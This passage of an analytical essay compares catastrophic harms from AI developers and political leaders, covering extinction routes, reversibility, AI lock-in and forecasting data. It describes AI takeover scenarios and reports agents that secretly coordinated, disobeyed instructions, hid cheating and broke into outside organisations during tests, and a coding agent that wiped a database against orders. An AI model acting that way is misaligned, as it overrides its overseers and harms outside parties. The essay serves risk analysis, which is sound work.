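**Nuclear war.** An AI system could help start a nuclear war, for example by shortening the time officers have to check a false alarm. The harm would be much the same as in a war that leaders start without AI. Vermeer's team concluded that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors, because people are too widely scattered and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Such a war could still kill billions, but the political leaders who keep the weapons ready would share responsibility.

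**Failing infrastructure.** Electricity, water, transport and medicine could all come to rely on a few AI systems. A flaw in one of those systems could then stop many services, or one failed service could bring down others. City dwellers who depend on daily food deliveries would suffer most, and farmers who grow their own food would suffer much less. There is also a limit to the harm. One sceptic in *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, says that an AI dependent on human infrastructure would stop working if civilisation collapsed, which would leave some people alive.

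**Engineered disease.** AI could help someone design a pathogen, although making and spreading one also takes laboratory skill. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. A disease would have to kill 99.99994% of humanity to leave only 5,000 survivors. His team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably be lethal enough. Reaching everyone would be harder, because some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger.

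**Greenhouse gases.** Warming from carbon dioxide alone would probably leave some places habitable, such as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries. Vermeer's team estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The gases would affect everyone because the whole world shares an atmosphere. An AI would have to secretly produce nearly as much gas, by mass, as the plastic humanity makes in a year, which is hard to imagine while people control their factories and monitor the air.

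In one branch of the AI 2027 scenario, which Alex Wennerberg quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), an AI infects almost everyone with slow-acting biological weapons and then sends drones after the few survivors. This explains how the harm reaches people in bunkers and submarines, but it assumes that the AI still has working robots, factories and power supplies after nearly everyone who maintains them has died.

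Vermeer started out more sceptical, but concluded that it would be immensely difficult but possible for AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help it while hiding its plans, and keep working without people. He also thinks none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that once people had permanently lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked to kill the remaining population, and that past genocides show killing needs little technology. This is a good answer to the claim that humans are too scattered to kill, but it assumes a permanent loss of control, which is the step that most needs evidence.

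Vermeer's first condition seems to conflict with Sienicki and Sienicki's argument that AI needs no hostility to cause a catastrophe. A system wouldn't have to hate people to kill them, since it might do so because they were in the way of some other goal. But killing the last survivors would take sustained action against them, or a change to the planet that left them nowhere to live. A brief malfunction in an otherwise controllable system would be very unlikely to do either.

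The main difference between the worst cases for AI and nuclear weapons is that an AI that could maintain itself might keep causing harm after the first disaster. A nuclear war would tend to destroy the states and armies fighting it, so the attacks would eventually stop. If such an AI is possible, AI developers could cause a worse outcome than political leaders could with existing weapons. Otherwise, the worst outcomes are much closer, and both could involve billions of deaths.

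AI disasters that fall short of extinction would need far fewer things to go wrong. A pandemic as deadly as the influenza of 1918, relative to population, would kill about 240 to 480 million people today, and someone using AI to cause one wouldn't need drones or a way to reach remote islands. So proof that AI couldn't kill everyone wouldn't show that it was less dangerous than a dictator. Forecasters have begun to consider these smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that asks about AI disasters killing anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population.

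### Harm short of death

Death tolls leave out many of the people a catastrophe harms. Survivors of the Second World War included rape victims, forced labourers and tens of millions of refugees. Many children who lived through Mao's famine suffered lasting health damage. Survivors of a nuclear war would suffer burns, disease, displacement and psychological trauma, and frightened governments might take away civil liberties.

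Loss of freedom is the hardest of these harms to compare. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which people remain numerous and even prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over how the world develops. Such a future could affect all 8 billion people without killing any of them. A prisoner in one of Stalin's labour camps also lost control over his life, but he was cold, hungry and in danger of dying. Counting both as people without freedom would hide an enormous difference in severity.

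One way to combine the severity of a harm with the number of people harmed is to convert both into lost years of life. Suppose a dictator sends 20 million people to camps for ten years each, and that ten years in a camp are as bad as losing five years of life. The total is 100 million lost years, equal to 2.5 million deaths if each death takes away 40 years. Counting each year in a camp as a full lost year would double the total. The same method could apply to people living comfortably under an AI they can't overrule, but there is far less agreement about how much they would have lost, since some would barely notice and others would regard it as a disaster.

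### Where the harm falls

Two disasters can kill the same number of people but leave the world in very different conditions. In the simplest case, the harm stays inside one state, as it did in Mao's famine and does in many civil wars. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* compares 264 civil wars since 1946 with wars between states and finds that civil wars tend to kill fewer people but can last far longer.

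When harm stays inside one state, other countries can help. In 1961, during a famine, China began buying large amounts of surplus grain from Canada and Australia. But a government that caused a disaster can also keep help out. China had continued to export grain during the famine and denied abroad that its people were starving, so the help came too late for millions.

Other harms cross borders and can be worse for bystanders than for the countries that start them. This table shows how much the Rutgers team expected national food supplies to change in the second year after two of its wars, with no trade and half of the livestock grain going to people:

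| Country | After the 47-million-tonne war between India and Pakistan | After the 150-million-tonne war |
|---|---|---|
| India | −18% | −65% |
| Pakistan | −16% | −84% |
| United Kingdom | −72% | −94% |
| United States | −79% | −99% |
| China | −82% | −99.6% |
| Russia | −89% | −99% |

India and Pakistan lose much less food than Russia or the United States because their warmer climates can withstand more cooling. The figures exclude damage from the bombs, which would devastate both countries. Indian and Pakistani leaders could cause mass starvation in countries whose people had no say in the war.

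Australia would do unusually well. Without trade, wheat would supply almost half of its calories, and in the team's model its wheat harvest falls only slightly or even rises. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. These results are less certain than they look because the model treats all wheat as spring wheat and uses national averages, which hide local shortages. Large numbers of refugees would probably try to reach both countries. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so its farms would soon run short of diesel if imports stopped, which could keep food from reaching people even if enough were grown.

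A good refuge from one danger may be useless against another. New Zealand's climate would help it survive a nuclear winter, and its distance from other countries would help it keep out a disease if it closed its borders before the first infected passenger arrived. Neither advantage would protect it from heat-trapping gases that made the whole planet uninhabitable, or from an AI that searched for survivors. These last two dangers would leave no safe place to shelter, and they are the most plausible routes to extinction considered here. Political leaders have no obvious way to cause either with nuclear weapons alone.

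AI could also stop a place from serving as a refuge without killing anyone there. If hospitals, ports and power companies in fifty countries used the same AI system, one flaw could disable them all on the same day. Each country might cope easily if its neighbours could send engineers and supplies, but the neighbours would be dealing with the same emergency.

Surviving regions matter first because they can send food, medicine and fuel while victims are still alive, and take in refugees. Later, they can supply machines, seeds and trained people for rebuilding. The United States did much of this for western Europe after 1945 because the war had left its mainland factories and farms intact. A disaster that killed the same number of people but damaged every industrial country equally would leave no country able to do this. Whether the survivors could recover without help is a question about reversibility.

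Concentrated deaths can also be worse than the same number spread widely. A disaster that kills 1% of the people in every country kills about 80 million people, as does one that kills everyone in a country of 80 million. The first leaves every society able to function. The second destroys a state and perhaps a language and a culture, but leaves the rest of the world undamaged. Neither concentrated harm nor harm spread thinly is always worse.

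On an impartial view, which gives equal weight to everyone's interests, victims count equally wherever they live. A child who starves in Lagos has lost as much as a child who starves in London. Location matters because it affects other people's chances of rescue and recovery. A president has special duties to his own citizens, who may reasonably expect him to protect them first, but those duties don't reduce the harm he does abroad. If an American president started a war that killed 10 million people in Asia, or an American company released an AI system that did, the toll would be 10 million in either case.

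## Can the harm be undone?

People call a catastrophe irreversible for three reasons. It may have killed people. It may have destroyed institutions such as courts, elections or banks, which survivors can often rebuild, although this may take decades. Or it may have removed the ability to correct mistakes, for example by putting in charge a ruler or an AI system that nobody can remove. Political leaders have killed people and destroyed institutions many times. Nobody has yet taken away humanity's ability to correct its mistakes, which is what people who worry about AI fear most apart from extinction.

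A disaster can do some harm that can be undone and some that can't. West Germany had an elected parliament by 1949 and a booming economy a few years later, but the Nazis had murdered about six million Jews, and most of the Yiddish-speaking communities of eastern Europe never came back. It therefore makes little sense to give a disaster a single score for reversibility.

### How duration can outweigh size

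Institutions that eventually recover still do harm in the meantime, and a small tyranny that lasts can do more of it than a large one that soon falls. One way to compare them is in person-years, where one person-year is one person living under a regime for one year. Suppose one regime oppresses 50 million people for 8 years and another oppresses 5 million people for 100 years:

50,000,000 × 8 = 400 million person-years

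5,000,000 × 100 = 500 million person-years

The smaller regime does more harm in total, overtaking the larger one after 80 years, although it never oppresses more than a tenth as many people at once. This calculation assumes that both regimes are equally cruel and that a year of oppression is equally bad whoever suffers it. Some people would consider the smaller regime even worse, because it takes away entire lives, whereas most victims of the larger one live in freedom before or afterwards. The calculation already counts permanence as extra years, so adding a separate penalty for permanence would count those years twice.

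### Why a way out is valuable

Irreversibility also matters when someone is deciding whether to take a risk. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. Wilderness can't be restored once it is developed. If better information is on its way, preserving the land therefore has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because people can still develop the land later if the information favors it.

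A simple example has two periods. A project gains 10 in the first period, and there is a 30% chance that it proves harmful in the second. If the owners can then leave at a cost of 5, the project's expected value is:

10 − 0.30 × 5 = 8.5

If they can't leave and must bear a harm of 50, it is:

10 − 0.30 × 50 = −5

The project is equally likely to go wrong in both cases, but it is worth doing only if the owners can get out.

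Now suppose the owners can wait until the second period, find out whether the project is harmful, and go ahead only if it is safe. Waiting is worth 0.70 × 10 = 7. They should therefore wait if there is no way out, since going ahead is then worth −5, and go ahead if there is one, since that is worth 8.5. If the unavoidable harm is 20, going ahead is worth 10 − 0.30 × 20 = 4. The project would then pass a simple cost-benefit analysis, but the owners would still do better to wait.

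AI developers and political leaders both make some decisions they can reverse and some they can't. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. A president can cancel a tariff but can't call back a missile in flight.

The example makes waiting look better than it often is, because in it waiting has no downside and the information arrives anyway. AI developers can reply that they learn how a system behaves only by building it. That is a good reason to build small systems in closed conditions, but a much weaker reason to release a large one. Waiting also doesn't preserve any options for humanity if a rival is certain to take the same risk just as soon.

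### Is killing everyone much worse than killing almost everyone?

Extinction removes every option at once, and some philosophers think this makes it far worse than the number of deaths alone would. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree.

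Parfit's argument depends on how long humanity could last. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and he thought the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years. If 1% of today's population survived, 80 million people would be left to start again. Killing them too would prevent the rest of human history, which might be most of it.

Even a much shorter future contains a huge number of people. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at any time and lives of 80 years. About 100 million people would be born each year, or 100 trillion in total, which is 12,500 times the number alive today. Besides the lost lives and happiness, Parfit cared about the science, art and moral progress that would never happen.

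Extinction would kill 8 billion people, only 1.6 times as many as a nuclear war that killed 5 billion, but if Parfit is right, it could be thousands of times worse. Someone who agrees with him and believes that AI could cause extinction but nuclear weapons couldn't might rank AI developers as more dangerous than political leaders, even if the chance of extinction were tiny.

A common objection is that people who never exist don't lose anything. On this view, extinction is terrible for everyone alive at the time but has no later victims. Killing everyone is then worse than killing 99% of people mainly because 80 million more people die, far fewer than the 7.9 billion deaths that separate peace from killing 99%.

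Parfit replied with what he called the non-identity problem. Almost any major policy affects who has children with whom, and when, so after a few generations it has changed who exists. If a government leaves behind a ruined planet, the people who live there might owe their existence to the policy that ruined it. In that case, the policy has made none of them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but most people still think the government did something wrong. This is a serious problem for the view that an act can be bad only if it makes someone worse off. But it doesn't prove that creating a happy person is as important as saving one who already exists.

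Other objections accept that future people matter but question how good or how long their future would be. Some futures might be worse than extinction. Grey and Segerie discuss suffering risks, in which the future contains vastly more suffering than all of history, perhaps because people create enormous numbers of artificial minds that can feel pain. Humanity might also die out fairly soon anyway. If the chance of extinction were 10% in every century, humanity would last about 1,000 years on average, and about 100 billion people would be born instead of the earlier figure of 100 trillion. That is still over twelve times the number alive today. The survivors of a catastrophe that killed 99% of people might also fail to recover, in which case it would destroy much the same future as extinction.

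In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether the public shares Parfit's judgement. Their studies involved about 2,500 people from Britain and the United States. In the basic version, participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who gave the expected order then said which difference was greater. Only about 23% of them chose the difference between 80% and everyone dying.

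Other participants saw different versions. Close to half agreed with Parfit when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. About half did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and roughly three quarters did when they were told that the survivors would build a far better world.

The infertility version removes the immediate deaths but keeps the lost future, so the rise in agreement suggests that many people in the basic version were thinking about the dead and hardly at all about later generations. But about half still disagreed with Parfit after a direct reminder of the long term, so forgetting later generations can't be the whole explanation. A ranking of AI developers and political leaders that depends mostly on unborn people therefore rests on a judgement that much of the public doesn't share, though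 the experiments don't show who is right.

### How often do countries recover from autocracy?

Most of the damage political leaders do falls well short of extinction, and there is a long record of what followed. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores how democratic countries have been in each year since 1900. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores to identify substantial declines in democracy that led within about five years to a substantial recovery. Nord (2025) later reported that countries reversed 102 of 198 declines between 1900 and 2023, or 52%.

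That figure also counts dictatorships that became harsher and then returned to their earlier level, so the record of countries that started as democracies is more relevant. Nord and Lindberg (2025) report 99 declines that began in democracies. Democracy broke down completely in about 80% of them, but the breakdown was often temporary. Of the 99 declines, 46% ended in a recovery after the breakdown, on average within about five years of the start of the decline.

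Many of the recoveries are temporary too. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) looked at countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. Before 1994, about 82% of the recoveries lasted at least five years. Since then, only two have, in Mali and Malawi, and neither country was still a democracy in the sixth year. The failure rate since 1994 is about 90%, whether the total is the 21 recoveries the paper reports or the 19 it uses to calculate its percentage. That rate could be somewhat too high if it includes countries that recovered less than five years before the data ended.

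One reason is that a defeated leader's allies often stay in their jobs. President Mahinda Rajapaksa of Sri Lanka spent ten years weakening the courts and repressing journalists before he lost the 2015 election. His successor, Maithripala Sirisena, promised to limit the president's powers, but many of the institutions he wanted to reform were still full of Rajapaksa loyalists. In 2018 Sirisena dismissed the prime minister and gave the post to Rajapaksa. The move failed, but Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency a year later.

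Bianchi and colleagues are right that a quick recovery can leave much of the damage in place. But their evidence is mixed when the comparison is with permanent harms. A country that keeps swinging between democracy and dictatorship is in serious trouble, but its dictators keep losing power. The reversal figures leave out the more worrying cases. North Korea and Eritrea, for example, can hardly appear in them, because Nord and colleagues measure declines from an earlier level and neither country could decline much further.

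### What changes when a dictator dies?

Even a dictator who never loses an election will eventually die. Whether his death helps depends on how much the regime relies on one person. That reliance is hard to measure because leaders often die or lose power during a crisis that would have changed the country anyway.

In *Hit or Miss?* (2007; final version 2009), Jones and Olken got around this problem by comparing successful assassinations with failed attempts. Whether an attempt succeeds is often a matter of luck. In 1939, bad weather forced Hitler to take a train instead of flying, so he left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him. Jones and Olken found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Their main comparison used the 251 attempts in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb.

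A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after the killing of an autocrat than after a failed attempt on one. The difference was still visible ten years later but much weaker after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect, presumably because elections and courts limit how much depends on one person. Part of the difference might come from autocrats who survived and then cracked down, although Jones and Olken think the successful killings explain most of it.

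Leaders' natural deaths are a better guide to the effects of old age, and they changed much less. Jones and Olken found that these deaths had some effect on institutions, but only under the most extreme autocrats. A dictatorship often survives the dictator's death. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, even though two of its three leaders died in office.

### Why nuclear war is different

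Harms that need constant effort are limited because leaders leave office. A prison camp has to be guarded every day, so a new government can free the people who are still alive. But a nuclear war might need only one order to start. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and the crew that launched it can't call it back. If the president who gave the order lost power an hour later, his successor might prevent a second attack but couldn't undo the first.

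Many of the victims would still be alive at that point. In the Rutgers team's scenarios, most of them starve over the next two years, possibly after the leader who started the war is gone. A new government could save some of them by sharing food, but it would have no practical way to clear the soot from the stratosphere.

Even so, humanity could probably still rebuild after a nuclear war. Grey and Segerie list it among the catastrophes that allow an eventual recovery, and they cite an argument that a permanent collapse of civilisation is possible but extremely unlikely. Nobody can be sure, because no worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed. Survivors would still have books, tools and scrap metal, but less of the easily mined fuel that powered the first industrial revolution.

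### Can people recover from a loss of control over AI?

"Loss of control" over an AI system can mean anything from a brief nuisance to a permanent disaster, partly because people define the term differently. The EU's code of practice counts any situation in which people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* counts only situations with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's live database after someone told it not to change anything. That could count as loss of control under the EU's definition but not the report's, because people could easily stop the system.

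Stix and colleagues plotted such cases by severity and persistence. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 gave enough detail for a rough estimate of the economic damage. The 12 include pandemics, infrastructure failures, a large war and four cases of human extinction. The estimates range from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Stix and colleagues call the mildest events "deviations", the damaging but containable ones "bounded" loss of control, and the permanent ones, such as extinction, "strict" loss of control.

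The plot can't show whether the worst scenarios are also the hardest to stop. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so each scenario's two scores are identical. They argue that a disaster usually costs more the longer it lasts. That is often true, but an asteroid can do enormous damage in a minute, and a minor computer virus can circulate for years.

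Their scale also makes very different disasters look similar. It runs from 0 to 100 and is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in damage adds the same number of points:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A $30 billion disaster scores about 71 and extinction scores 100, although extinction costs about 18,000 times as much. A logarithmic scale is a sensible way to fit such a wide range onto one chart, but the distance between two points is a poor guide to how much worse one disaster is than the other.

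Persistence in this study also differs from irreversibility, because it measures how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing, not how hard it is to repair what has already happened. An engineered disease that killed 10 million people in a month and then died out would have low persistence, but the deaths would be permanent. Reversibility matters most in scenarios where people survive but lose their influence over the future, but Stix and colleagues left these out because the outcome was too uncertain for their method.

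### Could AI make a regime permanent?

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed argument that AI could make harm irreversible. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work that people can, would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't claim that this is likely.

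Their argument is easiest to follow by considering why regimes have ended in the past and how AI might prevent it. The last column of this table adds some ways in which the plan could fail:

| Why regimes end | How AI might prevent it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies and successors want something else | AI systems keep following the ruler's stored goals | The goals may be unclear in situations that the ruler never imagined |
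| Soldiers and officials refuse orders | AI systems do their jobs | The AI systems may not obey either |
| The regime's aims drift over generations | Copies check each other and reset any that have changed | Every copy may have the same flaw |
| A foreign power defeats the regime | The regime dominates the whole world | Rivals may have equally good AI |

Digital storage matters to the argument because a computer can copy information exactly and correct errors. A constitution on paper also survives for centuries, but each generation of judges interprets it differently. An AI system that understood what the founders meant could keep interpreting the constitution the same way, and a backup could replace the system if it began to change.

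Much of this depends on whether people can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they choose. If they can't, a would-be permanent ruler might lose control of the systems meant to keep him in power. That would prevent his permanent rule but could lead to something worse. The argument also requires one regime to defeat or absorb all its serious rivals, which no state has ever done.

Others have doubted whether anyone can predict so far ahead. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but he admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". He had no detailed technical report to support it, only informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 paper goes much further than those notes but is still a theoretical argument about machines that nobody has built.

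Even if a regime ruled all 8 billion people for only a century, rather than a million years, that would be 800 billion person-years, or 2,000 times as many as under the regime that oppressed 50 million people for 8 years. The comparison assumes that both regimes are equally harsh, but a permanent government might not be. People have often tried to make good rules permanent. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity. Germans can still replace the whole constitution, whereas a regime run by obedient AI systems might leave nobody able to do even that. A rule that looks excellent today could then do lasting harm if it turned out to be a mistake.

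Political leaders, as well as AI developers, could use AI to make their power permanent. A small group inside a company might use AI to seize power, but a dictator already has an army, a police force and a country. He can't ensure that they will always be loyal, but he could try to do so by buying, stealing or building the right AI systems. If he succeeded, the failure of past dictatorships would give us little reason to expect his to fail.

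## How likely is the harm, and how good is the evidence?

The evidence that political leaders will cause mass deaths is much stronger than the evidence that AI developers will, because leaders have done it many times. The difference is smaller for the worst cases. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so its probability is partly guesswork. The probability of extinction from AI is almost entirely guesswork, and estimates for periods of about a decade range from one in a million to more than one in ten.

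### The record on leaders

Wars are common enough for us to estimate their frequency from past cases. There were 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, or about one every two years, so it would be very surprising if the next ten years had none. Famines and massacres caused by governments are rarer, but they have happened under many kinds of regime. This history is enough to conclude that some leaders will kill many people, even without a theory of how leaders think.

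Nuclear war is different. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used one in war in the 81 years since. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it p. The highest value of p that would still give 81 quiet years at least 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.6%

A chance of 3.6% a year is about 31% over ten years. But we would also expect to have seen no such catastrophe since 1945 if the yearly chance were one in 10,000. The record alone is therefore consistent with a risk over the next decade anywhere from negligible to nearly one in three.

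Near misses provide some evidence about the likelihood of nuclear war. In 1979 a training scenario ran by mistake on computers connected to the live US warning system, and officers briefly saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. But nobody can observe how close such an incident came to war. If there were ten equally serious incidents and each had a 1% chance of ending in war, the total risk was about 10%. If each had a 10% chance, it was about 65%. The world could have avoided war in all ten because the safety checks worked or because it was lucky.

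The Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, doesn't help much with this comparison. The clock is symbolic, as Liron Shapira discussed with Daniel Holz, a physicist who helps set it. It can't be converted into a probability, and it covers several dangers at once.

### What stands in for a record on AI

Superhuman AI has no track record, so one way to judge the risk of its arrival is to look at how often similar events have ended badly. Zach Freitas-Groff tried this in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, using several groups of events, or reference classes.

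One class is inventions that seemed threatening when they were new. None has killed everyone, but that doesn't make the chance zero for the next one. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption for a probability about which little is known (a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5) and updates it on the record. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is:

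0.5 / (n + 1)

Counting seven past inventions as threatening gives about 6%, and counting eighty gives about 0.6%. These figures are close to the ends of his range. The tenfold difference comes entirely from this count, which is a matter of opinion.

Another class is the arrival of a much more intelligent species. Many large animals died out soon after humans reached their habitats, and the highest figure in this class is 67%. A third class is other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and supernovae, and its highest figure is 0.056%. Overall, Freitas-Groff puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six. He calls the exercise rough and means it only as a starting point. Someone who thinks AI is like a new species will be far more worried than someone who thinks it is like a new machine, and we can't tell from these figures which of them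 is right.

### The Hugging Face incident

Real incidents are the other substitute. The most important so far is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to the Breakthrough Journal, the agents communicated secretly on message boards, disobeyed instructions and covered up their cheating. OpenAI had given them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, the test environment was poorly secured, and the company had deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. Earlier training had rewarded undetected cheating.

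Within days, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and Meta reported another in August, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC7 Los Angeles.

The attack is good evidence that AI agents can escape a weak test environment, work together and attack an outsider without anyone telling them to. Those are early steps in most accounts of how people could lose control of AI. The attack is very little evidence of whether AI could do the later steps, such as surviving a determined attempt at shutdown or killing people on a large scale. The agents were trying to succeed at a test, and people stopped them.

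Bayes' rule gives a rough way to decide how much such an incident should change someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose someone thought there was a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, and that an attack like this was three times as likely if AI was on course to cause one as if it wasn't. Their odds would go from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. These numbers are invented, but the method is useful because people have to estimate how likely the attack would have been if AI were ordinary software that its makers had trained badly and secured carelessly. Anyone who thinks it would have been just as likely in that case has no reason to change their estimate.

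Dario Amodei has extrapolated much further. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (reported in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). He said only that this could happen, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't. But his prediction is easier to check than most claims about extinction because it gives a time frame and a mechanism. The damage he describes is also far short of extinction.

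The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. He doubts that such agents could become superintelligent but expects them to do serious harm, and he thinks companies could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue. He points out that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. That is reassuring about current products, although OpenAI did the check itself. If Newport is right, extinction is much less likely than the companies' researchers say, but the developers are more responsible for whatever danger remains, because they could easily avoid it.

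### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the first large attempt to get careful forecasts of AI and nuclear catastrophe from the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or extinction risk in general, and the others were superforecasters, people who have predicted political and economic events unusually accurately, mostly no more than two years ahead.

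Participants made forecasts alone and then revised them in teams, where they had to explain their reasoning in writing. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. It couldn't reward accuracy about the year 2100, so it rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say. The table gives the median forecasts from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. "Catastrophe" means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

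| Risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

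The superforecasters' ranking of nuclear and AI risks depends on both the harm and the date. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but only about twice as likely by 2100. They also thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause it by 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. In relative terms, the gaps were similar. The AI experts' figure for AI extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' figure. A reader's comment on the same page gives the nuclear experts' median for nuclear extinction by 2100 as 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

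This could be because experts know more, or because people who fear a danger are more likely to spend their careers on it. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, so those who finished may have been unusually committed.

The arguments didn't bring the groups' views closer, and few people changed their minds. Participants disagreed mostly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any practical way to kill so many people. They also disagreed about how humans would behave. Some expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because the risk would be obvious, while others expected people to hand over control because AI would be much more efficient.

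The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, answers about extinction were roughly a million times lower when people gave odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. The format probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody tested them. Even a small fraction of that effect would exceed the gap between their forecasts.

Some of the short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts had given it 8.6%.

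This is a reason to think that the superforecasters' figures for AI risk were too low. Hadshar and the institute report a follow-up survey in which the superforecasters who took part raised their median for AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. But this doesn't show that the experts were right about the risk, because someone can correctly predict that AI will become very good at mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. The two groups were also about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate.

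### Newer forecasts

The institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's chances that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

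| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100, and attributes about two thirds of the risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share is about 30%. The institute notes that some experts think AI will play a part in almost every kind of catastrophe, so one expert might count an AI-assisted nuclear war as an AI catastrophe and another might not. The risk attributed to AI could therefore include wars ordered by political leaders.

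We can estimate the risks for the ten years to the end of 2036 by drawing a straight line between the forecasts for 2030 and 2050. This gives an AI catastrophe a chance of about 0.4% if progress is slow and 2.2% if it is rapid. A nuclear catastrophe gets about 0.9%, based on superforecasters' figures from 2022, which also include the risk from the four years since then. The comparison is crude because the AI figures come from experts in 2026, and experts tend to give higher numbers than superforecasters. Still, it suggests that which danger is greater over the next decade depends on how fast AI improves.

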